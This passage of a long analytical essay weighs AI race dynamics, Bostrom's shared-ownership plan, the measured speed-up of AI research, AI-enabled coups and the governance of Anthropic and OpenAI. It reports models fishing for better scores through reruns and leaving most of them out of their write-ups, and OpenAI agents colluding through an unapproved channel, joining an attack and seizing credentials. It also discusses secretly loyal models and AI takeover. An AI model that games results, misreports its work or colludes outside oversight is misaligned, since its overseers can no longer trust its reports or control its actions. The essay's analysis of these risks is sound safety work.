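Bostrom says the participation that open global investment offers is "certainly not enough" to persuade China to give up its own AI projects, and the United States might still refuse to sell its best systems abroad. He expects investment to make rivals somewhat less hurried, and thinks it could be the deciding factor if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

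The two-state model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a rough idea of how much a stake in a rival's project might weaken the incentive to race. With the numbers used earlier, racing became the better choice, whatever the rival did, once the winner's advantage passed about 0.47. If each state owned a fifth of the other's project, so that a fifth of the winner's advantage went to the loser, that threshold would rise to almost 0.7. With an advantage of 0.8, a state would still do better to race while its rival paused, but its payoff would be only 0.62, compared with 0.60 for pausing.

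The argument for shared ownership assumes that the advantage of having superintelligence consists of things a company can pay out. A Chinese shareholder in an American superintelligence would receive dividends, but these would not protect Chinese submarines from it. Owning a stake would therefore reduce the commercial reasons for racing much more than the military ones.

The US government would also have to let China buy 20% of a leading AI company, which would be a major change in policy. It can block foreign investments on national security grounds, and in November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies even from renting American chips in Malaysia.

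### Criticisms of open global investment

Readers published several objections alongside Bostrom's paper, and he answered many of them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that the plan would protect the fortunes of founders and early investors who, in his view, had made extinction more likely. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to encourage another AI laboratory. Bostrom replied that these people had followed the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily. Another reader suggested making AI companies liable for near-disasters and requiring them to insure against the cost, which would at least charge them for future risks.

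Other readers thought the plan was too similar to the present system. Most people could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, except indirectly through investors such as Microsoft and Amazon. The people who run a company can also use it for purposes that its shareholders never chose. One reader thought xAI had biased its chatbot Grok towards the Republican Party, and he feared that the builders of a superintelligence would make it favour themselves. Bostrom answered that officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse.

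Bostrom's stronger reply is that the plan would create two vetoes, because a dangerous system would need approval from both the company and the government, whereas a state project would need only the government's. This would help only if the company and the government were independent. But Bostrom also says that ordinary regulation would be too slow in a fast takeoff, and that the company might need to work unusually closely with officials, perhaps with some of them inside the company. A president who could put loyal people in both the company and the government might then control both vetoes. The same closeness could help either side attempt a coup.

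A reader who knew China asked whether the plan could work in a country where the ruling party can interfere with companies and courts offer investors little protection. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would, by definition, have to give foreign investors reliable rights. That requirement makes a Chinese version attractive in theory but no more likely to happen. In practice the plan works best for companies in the United States, and even there it depends on the government keeping its promises.

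One reader raised the most basic objection, that nobody should build AGI until people know how to make it safe. Bostrom agreed that his plan was the wrong one for anyone who wanted a complete halt, but he thought researchers were more likely to align AI than governments were to shut it down. He also accepted that the plan has no special remedy for an AI that tries to take over by itself, which he said was a problem for every way of organising AI development.

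### The Windfall Clause

A company can share its gains without giving up ownership by adopting a windfall clause, a promise to give away extreme profits if it ever earns them. In the version O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020, the promise takes effect when profits reach a set share of world economic output.

Suppose a company promises to give away a fifth of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, which is roughly $1.2 trillion. If it then earned $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $360 billion, or about $44 for every person on Earth. An early promise would make such a sum easier to give away. Shareholders might sue directors who suddenly donated $360 billion, but if the company had made the promise early, they would have bought their stock knowing about it.

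Money from the clause could reach the Kenyan farmer, who would get nothing from a stock market, but the clause would not give her or her government a vote on what the company did. The company might also avoid paying by moving profits into a subsidiary that had never signed, or by spending the money on chips before it counted as profit. Courts might not be able to make a company with a superintelligence pay after a takeoff.

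A government could impose something similar by law. Bostrom suggested an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP. One of his readers preferred a strict compulsory windfall clause, along with international limits on profits from harmful uses of AI. A tax would not depend on a company's goodwill, but most of the revenue would stay in the country that collected it unless governments agreed to share it.

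### How Bostrom's proposals changed

In 2014 Bostrom hoped that people would agree on the common good principle before anyone knew who would lead, and that cooperation would grow from that agreement. By 2025 several companies were openly trying to build AGI, and he was looking for an arrangement that powerful people would accept quickly. He now relied less on shared ideals and more on ownership, because a senator or foreign minister with shares in AGI Corp would have a personal reason not to interfere with it.

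Bostrom had already argued in 2014 that rivals take fewer risks when each has a stake in the others' success, and in 2017 he suggested that AI developers hold stock in one another. His 2025 plan centred on such stakes and opened them to the whole world. In 2014 he had also doubted that a world with several superintelligent powers would be safe, but the 2025 plan left open whether there should be one company or many.

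Bostrom also seems to have changed his view of how fast AI should be developed. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) contrasts his cautious 2014 book with his 2026 paper on the harms of delay, and calls the difference a striking evolution. That fairly describes the change in his emphasis, though the book had already mentioned the case for hurrying.

Bostrom says he has no great confidence in open global investment and mainly wants people to compare it with the alternatives. He would still favour all of humanity working together on AGI if the chance arose, but he wrote the plan for a world in which that chance does not arise.

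## Would being first give lasting control over everyone else?

The reasons for racing, for sabotaging a leader and for sharing ownership are all much weaker if rivals can soon catch up with whoever builds superintelligence first. A state or firm that came second would then lose some money and pride for a year or two, which would hardly justify a war. Yudkowsky's case for a ban would still hold, because he expects everyone to die, including the winner. Bostrom thought a short lead could become permanent if AI improved fast enough. As of December 2026, there is some evidence on how fast AI is improving and how long the leads are.

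### How a better model could become control

A developer with a better model could rule other people only if it used the model to get something they can't resist or do without.

Lasting control would probably begin with AI research. The leading developer can use its model to help build the next one, and if that model arrives sooner as a result, a lead of a few months becomes a larger gap in capability. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months once AI agents automate the research. The larger gap would make everything the leader tries next easier, though it would not yet give the leader power over anyone else.

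Hacking is the quickest way to use force because it needs no factories. Suppose the leader's agents find unknown flaws in a rival's power grid, military communications and AI laboratories, all in the same week. The leader could read the rival's plans and secretly sabotage its training runs. New weapons take longer to build, but a rival that can't train a better model may not catch up while the leader builds them.

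A country might also gain lasting control peacefully, through economic growth. Forethought's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) examines this possibility. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If AI and robots doubled its economy every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would produce 90% of the total after five years. But if the rest of the world learned to do the same after one year, the American share would stop rising at 39%.

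A one-year head start matters more than that only if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose the American economy doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, and the rest of the world follows the same path a year later. The American share of world output then reaches 74% in less than two years. A country could become that rich without breaking any treaty, and it could then build a larger military than all other countries combined.

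### A six-month lead, worked through

Suppose two developers improve at the same speed and one is six months ahead. If capability is measured in months of progress at that original speed, the gap between them is 6. Then the leader's AI becomes good enough at research to double the leader's speed, and the follower will get the same boost when it reaches the same level.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of the follower when its rate of progress doubles. Over the next six months, the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower makes six, so the gap grows from six months' worth to 12. If the follower's rate then doubles too, the gap stays at 12, but the follower can now cover it in six months. The leader's advantage in capability has doubled, but its lead in time is still six months.

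The result changes if speed doubles again after each additional 12 months' worth of progress. The table shows the capability gap under three assumptions.

| Months since the leader sped up | Only the leader ever speeds up | Each developer speeds up once | Speed keeps doubling for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| 10.5 | 16.5 | 12 | 27 |

In the last column, the gap grows without limit as month 12 approaches, although the follower is never more than six months behind. No real developer could sustain that growth, because it would run short of chips, electricity or good ideas, but a big enough jump before then might still be decisive.

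Copying shrinks the gap to what the leader has done since the follower's latest copy. If the follower can reproduce everything the leader knew two months ago, then after a single speed-up the gap is 4, smaller than at the start. If speed keeps doubling, the same two-month delay leaves a gap of 14 at month 10.5.

Stealing the finished model temporarily closes the gap completely, but the thief needs chips to run it. If it has so few chips that it can progress only half as fast as the leader, then after a single speed-up it will be 6 behind again within six months, unless it steals the next model too.

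### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence that a leader's pace can double comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

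METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

The estimate has weaknesses. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Much of a researcher's work also lacks the clear answers that benchmarks mostly have. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR for much of the estimate.

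Even if the factor of two is exactly right, it only supports the first row or two of the table above. We can't infer from it whether the speed will double again, and it covers only one company. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says its researchers use its own models throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. If both companies are speeding up, the middle column is a better guide than the column where only the leader speeds up.

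In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling implies. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training compute, so if algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought. If computing power for experiments and researchers' labour matter about equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

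By the same arithmetic, a second doubling could be much harder. If algorithms and training compute contributed equally at the old pace, then quadrupling that pace without buying chips any faster would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast. That would take 49 times the company's original labour, compared with 9 times for the first doubling.

Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, since each better model supplies more labour, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now forecast that an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers will arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given the present speed-up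 a chance of under 4%. They deserve credit for reporting this, but since their model was so wrong in August, it may still be unreliable in November.

METR looked for bottlenecks too. Lorica reports that it found no obvious ones that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for a decisive lead, and it is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

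### Whether AI can do the research alone

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked two models to invent a new way of improving a trained model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave each one 3,000 hours of time on advanced chips and no internet access. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

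On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure was only 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, which one model described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups left out most of these reruns.

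Newer models had probably read the human paper during training but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after some bad results. So the models seem to have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

These results fit METR's better than they appear to. A tool can make a skilled researcher much faster without being able to replace her. But Bostrom's crossover comes when AI does most of the work of improving itself, and Epoch's test suggests that AI can't yet do most of the inventive part of that work. It is only one test, of one kind of invention, and the two models tested without prior exposure to the answer are already out of date. The test also can't measure how much faster those models make a team of people who check their work.

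### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months, so a six-month lead, as in the example above, is fairly ordinary. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026.

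The gap looks larger in hacking, which matters more for domination than most skills do. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in British and American government tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known flaw and requires it to write a complete working attack. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its hacking ability level with that of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

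Other comparisons give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, and a small percentage can still mean a lead of several months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the index put the gap at 2.7% in April 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. If one model gets 97% of a test right and another gets 94%, the second makes twice as many mistakes, and its developer may need half a year to remove the extra mistakes.

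The leading American companies are closer to each other in capability than to China's. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. The top score rises by roughly 15 points a year, so Google was two to three months behind. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top, at around 174. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

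A near-tie on one index can hide differences in particular skills. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) uses a test built around fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on that test but was weak at software engineering. A company whose models are behind on average could still lead in the skill that speeds up its research.

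A more serious problem is that these rankings cover only public models. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could look like steady progress with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. A rival watching only the public scores could therefore think it was level when it was months behind. The title of METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), indicates that measurement is getting harder in any case.

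### Why a lead might not last

Ideas spread between AI developers. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a strong one by January 2025, so the biggest recent change in method gave OpenAI a lead of about four months. Equipment also spreads, despite export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Stewart adds that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

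A leader can respond by keeping more to itself. DeepSeek could study a reasoning model because OpenAI had put one on sale. A company that uses its best model only for its own research gives rivals much less to copy, and Anthropic's redactions serve the same purpose. But it is harder to keep secrets from a state than from a competitor. If an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, Lifland and colleagues expect that Chinese spies could probably steal the method and possibly the model. That danger will probably last some years, since laboratories can't rebuild their security in a few months.

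Physical bottlenecks would also slow the leader. A model can design a missile-defence system in an afternoon, but somebody still has to mine the metal, build the factory and test the interceptors. These delays probably rule out domination within days of a breakthrough, except perhaps through hacking. Domination over several years remains possible, because the same bottlenecks slow the followers. A country short of chips can't use a stolen model to catch up, and the leader may need only to stay ahead while it builds.

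The leader's growth would eventually slow as it reached limits on energy and land, and the others could then catch up. One reply, from Forethought, is that the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources in space before anyone else could get there. That would be a long way off even in a fast takeoff, and other countries would have some years to object.

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that a leader could conquer everyone. Delaney and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether a superintelligence could disable all of a rival's missiles. But no leader could safely test this beforehand, and a 5% chance of losing ten cities would deter most leaders from trying.

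Nuclear weapons are much less useful against a country that simply outgrows its rivals. No government would start a nuclear war because another country's economy had passed 60% or 70% of world output. By the time that country reached 90%, it might have working missile defences and be able to shut others out of most trade. Other nuclear states could still refuse its orders, so this would fall short of what Bostrom meant by complete world domination, though for countries without nuclear weapons the effect might be the same.

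Many people who expect a slow takeoff think it would prevent domination, because several developers would advance side by side and the others could unite against the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019). He argued that the advantage a lead gives depends on how much technology changes during it, so a lead of ordinary length could be enough to dominate if technology were changing much faster than usual, even without a sudden jump.

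Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War gives a rough idea of how much faster progress would have to be. For a seven-month lead to match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times as fast as it did then. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is a factor of two, and it applies to AI models rather than weapons. At that rate, a seven-month lead is worth 14 months of ordinary progress, and a competent army could probably cope with being that far behind. Kokotajlo's argument is sound, but it requires a far greater acceleration than anyone has measured so far.

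On present evidence, no developer or country is close to a decisive strategic advantage. Leads are short, and rivals have usually closed them. The case for worrying depends almost entirely on whether the acceleration compounds, and there is little public evidence on that question.

### Observations that would settle it

Some of these could come within a year or two:

- **A second doubling.** If METR repeats its assessment in late 2027 and still finds about twice the historical pace, the acceleration isn't compounding. A factor of four or more, mostly due to AI, would suggest that it is. OpenAI and Google would have to allow similar assessments before anyone could tell whether one company was pulling away.
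- **The lag in months, with unreleased models included.** An outside auditor could compare the companies' internal models without publishing them. If the second company stays two or three months behind while everyone speeds up, copying is working. A lag that grew to nine months would mean the leader had found something its rivals could not reproduce.
- **An invention made without help.** Epoch plans to repeat its test. A model that matched several human methods it had never seen, and reported its results honestly, would show that people were no longer holding the research back.
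- **A newer model against an older one.** In an exercise, attackers with the latest model could try to break into a copy of a power company's network while defenders used a model six months older. If the defenders usually held out, a six-month lead would not be enough to win by hacking.
- **Factories that speed up as much as software.** A large economy whose output doubled in two or three years would show that AI had overcome the main physical bottlenecks. Other countries would then need to know how soon they could do the same, since a delay of one year and a delay of five lead to very different shares of world output.

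## Could a firm or a small group seize that control?

A group would need a much smaller advantage to rule only its own country than to dominate the world. It would have to win over its own country's soldiers, police and officials, or find a way to do without them, but it would not have to defeat foreign armies or disable anyone's nuclear missiles. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make such a takeover possible even in established democracies.

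Such an AI would have to beat the best human experts only in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, so it could arrive before superintelligence. Forethought's summary of the argument lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to try to seize power. The same people would run the winning project in a race. Merging all the projects would end the race, but the leaders of the merged project could still try to seize power, and they would have no rivals to hold them in check.

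### Doing without soldiers and officials

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators have so far depended on other people. Suppose a president needs 20 officers to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, so the chance would be close to 90% even if the model were no more obedient than an officer.

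An AI workforce could also be far more obedient than that. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders will make it loyal to themselves, which they could do openly. A defence ministry might replace its planners, drone pilots and clerks one department at a time, and each time it would seem reasonable to want agents that follow orders from above. If the person at the top then gave an illegal order, everyone who might have refused it would be gone. To prevent this, developers could train the agents to put the law above any individual, and governments could agree on principles for using AI before replacing many people. These measures would not resolve cases in which the law is in dispute, such as when a president and a supreme court each claim final authority.

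A model can also be secretly loyal to one person. An executive could have it trained to behave normally in every test but to act for him when it got the chance. If the army, the tax office and the power companies all bought the model, it could act for him in all of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers so that one corrupted model could not control them all. A country with a single AI project could not follow the second recommendation.

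The events at OpenAI in 2026 cast doubt on audits. Not For Private Gain recounts that in May, staff noticed agents from separate test environments writing to each other on an improvised message board, but did not understand what it meant. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Nobody had trained those agents to conspire, and a loyalty planted deliberately would probably be harder to find. Audits would deserve more trust if independent teams regularly found loyalties that other researchers had planted as a test.

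Plotters might not need a disloyal model if only they had access to the best one. They could set thousands of copies to work on weapons, propaganda and break-ins while everyone else used older ones. Davidson and colleagues distinguish between one project being far ahead of the others and a few people controlling access within a leading project. They propose that developers enforce rules against misuse and share their best systems with several groups. For example, a legislature's investigators could use the same model as the president's staff. This need not make the model much easier to steal, because users would not need a copy of its trained parameters, but each additional user might misuse it.

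Davidson described three routes to power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. A faction could take over the existing armed forces, a private group could build an AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. The third route would be the hardest to recognise, because each step might be legal.

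A coup of this kind might also end with an AI in charge. One reader argued in a comment on *AI-enabled coups* that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily have people control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

### A president, a company and a thief

A head of government who ran a national project would hardly need secret loyalties, because he would already command the army and the intelligence services. He could also classify the project so that few people knew what it could do. The checks on him are elections, the legislature's control of money, the courts, and officials who refuse illegal orders. Courts can still restrain a government in its dealings with AI companies. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic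 by designating it a supply-chain risk. If the government had owned Anthropic, no independent company would have existed to bring the case. Judges also depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and AI could replace those officials.

A company's leaders would have the best access to the model but no army. Building one would require factories and take years, and people would notice. The leaders would be more likely to build a hidden loyalty to themselves into AI systems that the state buys, or to offer their services to an ambitious politician. Their directors and staff, competitors, regulators and the police could oppose them. The police are a strong check as long as their computers do not run on the company's model.

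Someone who stole a model would be in a weaker position than either. The owner would still have the original and probably far more chips to run it on, so the thief could do a lot of damage but would struggle to take over a country. An intruder who altered the model could achieve much more than one who copied it, because the owner would run the corrupted version on its own chips and sell it to customers. Developers guard against theft and tampering with encryption, limits on access and monitoring. During the 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, so a skilled intruder with a similar model might have got just as far. Tighter security would help, but if only a dozen people have access to the model, few people could report the chief executive for misusing it.

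### Who controls Anthropic

Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise to benefit humanity. Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, has an unusually elaborate structure for deciding who can hold its leaders to that promise. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that carry no right to profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the other to a holding company of the seven co-founders.

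The trust uses its share to elect and remove a majority of the directors, four out of seven. The trust itself has five seats, one of which was vacant in late October. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation, and the other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees choose their own successors. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public.

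The founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock can't dilute it, and that a founder could give away 98% of his stock and still have a say in how the holding company votes. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so founder control could last for decades. If only three founders were left, two of them could presumably direct the 50.1%.

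After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Staggering the terms would make it harder for an outsider to replace the whole board quickly.

The trust could lose its majority on the board, where it has four seats to the founders' three. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats, or its removal of that director without cause, and let the employees decide by vote. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. The founders and staff could thus keep a friendly director in that seat and, with the founders' three, have a majority. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

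For now, employees are a check because Anthropic could not run without them and the founders would have to persuade thousands of people. But as AI takes over more of the employees' work, fewer people might hold those votes, and a threat to resign would matter less.

It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. The Swiss magazine Bilanz reports in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) that the trust can stop company decisions. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit rule requiring executives to leave such a decision to the board. The trust can still replace directors, and directors can dismiss executives, but only after they find out what the executives are doing.

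### How OpenAI differs

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI and can replace them at any time, according to the company's *Our structure*. OpenAI's founders have no special share. The Foundation's power comes from a separate class of stock, so it would keep control even if it sold its 26% stake, according to Aguilar and Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition that has criticised the restructuring.

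The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general secured this power when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance.

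The main weakness is that most of the people overseeing the company also sit on its board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors do, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the safety committee's members work part-time.

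On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Stokel-Walker notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, so the episode is not a direct test of what happens when directors think a model is too dangerous. It does suggest that a board's legal power to dismiss a leader is of little use if the staff would leave with him.

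| What might happen | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investors demand a risky release | They can't outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors | They can't appoint directors, who must ignore share value in safety decisions |
| The chief executive ignores safety advice | Directors can dismiss him if they find out and have a majority | The safety committee can halt the release |
| Staff side with a reckless leader | Their vote could help him keep a majority on the board | Their revolt reversed a dismissal in 2023 |
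| Executives secretly use an unreleased model | The share structure does nothing to reveal it | The committee may ask questions but has no known staff to investigate |
| The government seizes the company | No protection | No protection |

Both structures protect the companies from their investors more than they protect the public from the companies' leaders. Outside evaluators might do more about secret misuse. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company and talk to its employees. Their task is to assess the models and safeguards, but they could also examine who gives the models orders, if OpenAI let them. It would be much stronger evidence about either company if its board stopped a release that the chief executive and most of the staff wanted.

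### One project or several

A single project would end the race and be easier to guard and audit. It would also leave fewer leaders who might attempt a coup.

With a single project, fewer leaders could attempt a coup, but each attempt would be more likely to succeed. Rival projects can hire whistleblowers, look for flaws in each other's models and supply the government with AI that does not depend on the plotters. Suppose each project's leader has a 5% chance of attempting a coup, and an attempt succeeds 80% of the time if there is only one project. The risk of a successful coup is then 4%. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries rises to 23%. If opposition from the other four cuts the success rate of each attempt to 10%, the overall risk falls to about 2.5%. If the success rate is 20%, the overall risk is 4.9%, and a single project is safer.

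Having several projects therefore protects against a coup only if they are close enough in capability to stop each other. In late 2026 the leading American companies are that close, at least judging by their public models. If the acceleration of AI research let one of them pull far ahead, the others could no longer do much to stop it, and their existence would still mean more people who might attempt a coup. Having several projects also doesn't protect against a president who can give orders to all of them.

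A single project could keep some of these checks by dividing control. One institution could train the model, another could approve its most dangerous uses, and a third could audit both. But each would have to be able to refuse the others, and they could not do that for long if the same president appointed all their heads or if the second and third depended on the first for their AI.

### Permanent tyranny or endless rivalry

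The strongest reason to avoid a singleton is that a coup inside it might be impossible to reverse. As Bostrom points out, a singleton has no neighbours to overthrow it. Replacing soldiers with loyal AI would make a tyrant even harder to remove, because the AI would not change sides or let a revolt succeed, and it could go on enforcing the ruler's instructions after he died. Even well-designed institutions might not prevent a coup forever. If a singleton had a 1% chance each year of falling to a tyrant and no chance of recovering, it would have a 63% chance of falling within a century. In a world of many states, some might fall while others remained free and could help them recover.

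People who favour a singleton answer that competing powers can't restrain themselves. Suppose two armies both require a human officer to approve every strike. If one drops the rule, it can react in seconds while the other takes minutes, so the other will probably drop it too. The officers removed from the chain of command could have refused to take part in a coup. Rivalry between states could therefore make tyranny within each of them more likely, and the risk of war would remain. A singleton would have no rival to keep up with, so it could keep its human officers.

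The second argument is weaker if rivals can enforce a few common rules, such as human approval for strikes, while staying independent. They would then get some of the main benefits of a singleton without giving total control to whoever captured it. Independent states can also merge later, whereas a tyranny may be impossible to break up. Someone who expects an AI war or a fatal accident before any such rules could take effect might still reasonably prefer the singleton.

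### International terms that would reach this danger

Limits on chips and training would prevent a coup only by stopping anyone from building AI capable of assisting one. Once an agreement permits a project, limiting the project's size doesn't determine who may give it orders.

Governments could agree on published rules for how models behave. The most important would require a model to refuse to help anyone, including its owner, seize power illegally. Because the rules would be public, generals and judges would know what the model was supposed to refuse and could recognise a version that had stopped refusing. Inspectors would have to test the model and then confirm that the project was still running the same one, for instance by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, though they might still miss a secret loyalty.

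Shared oversight would put foreign officials inside the project, with access to records of what its leaders asked the AI to do. A plotter would then have to deceive people whose careers did not depend on him. But governments would be reluctant to show foreigners their military requests, and a plotter could disguise requests for help with a coup as military ones.

The proposals for open global investment and an Intelsat-like project both include foreign vetoes, which are keys or switches that could disable the data centres if one government seized them. These vetoes would help only if the holders were willing to use them. Foreign governments would have good reason to stop a dictator who might attack them, but less reason to stop one who oppressed only his own people. Some might sell their consent, and an authoritarian government might welcome a fellow autocrat. Keys divided among several democracies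 would therefore protect Americans better than a single key in Beijing. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to give foreigners any say over who rules China.

A badly designed treaty could make coups easier. If the United States and China each agreed to allow only one project on their territory, each government would gain a monopoly at home with the other's approval. A better agreement would require each project to give several domestic institutions access to its best models, so that the country's head of government would not have exclusive access.

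## Could a secret project be caught in time?

An agreement on superintelligence prevents exclusive control only if its members discover cheating before it becomes decisive. That depends on how long a state can hide a project and how long the project takes. A state could cheat with newly made chips, chips that inspectors already watch, or chips it never declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect inspections to fail first against undeclared chips.

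### Methods and their readiness

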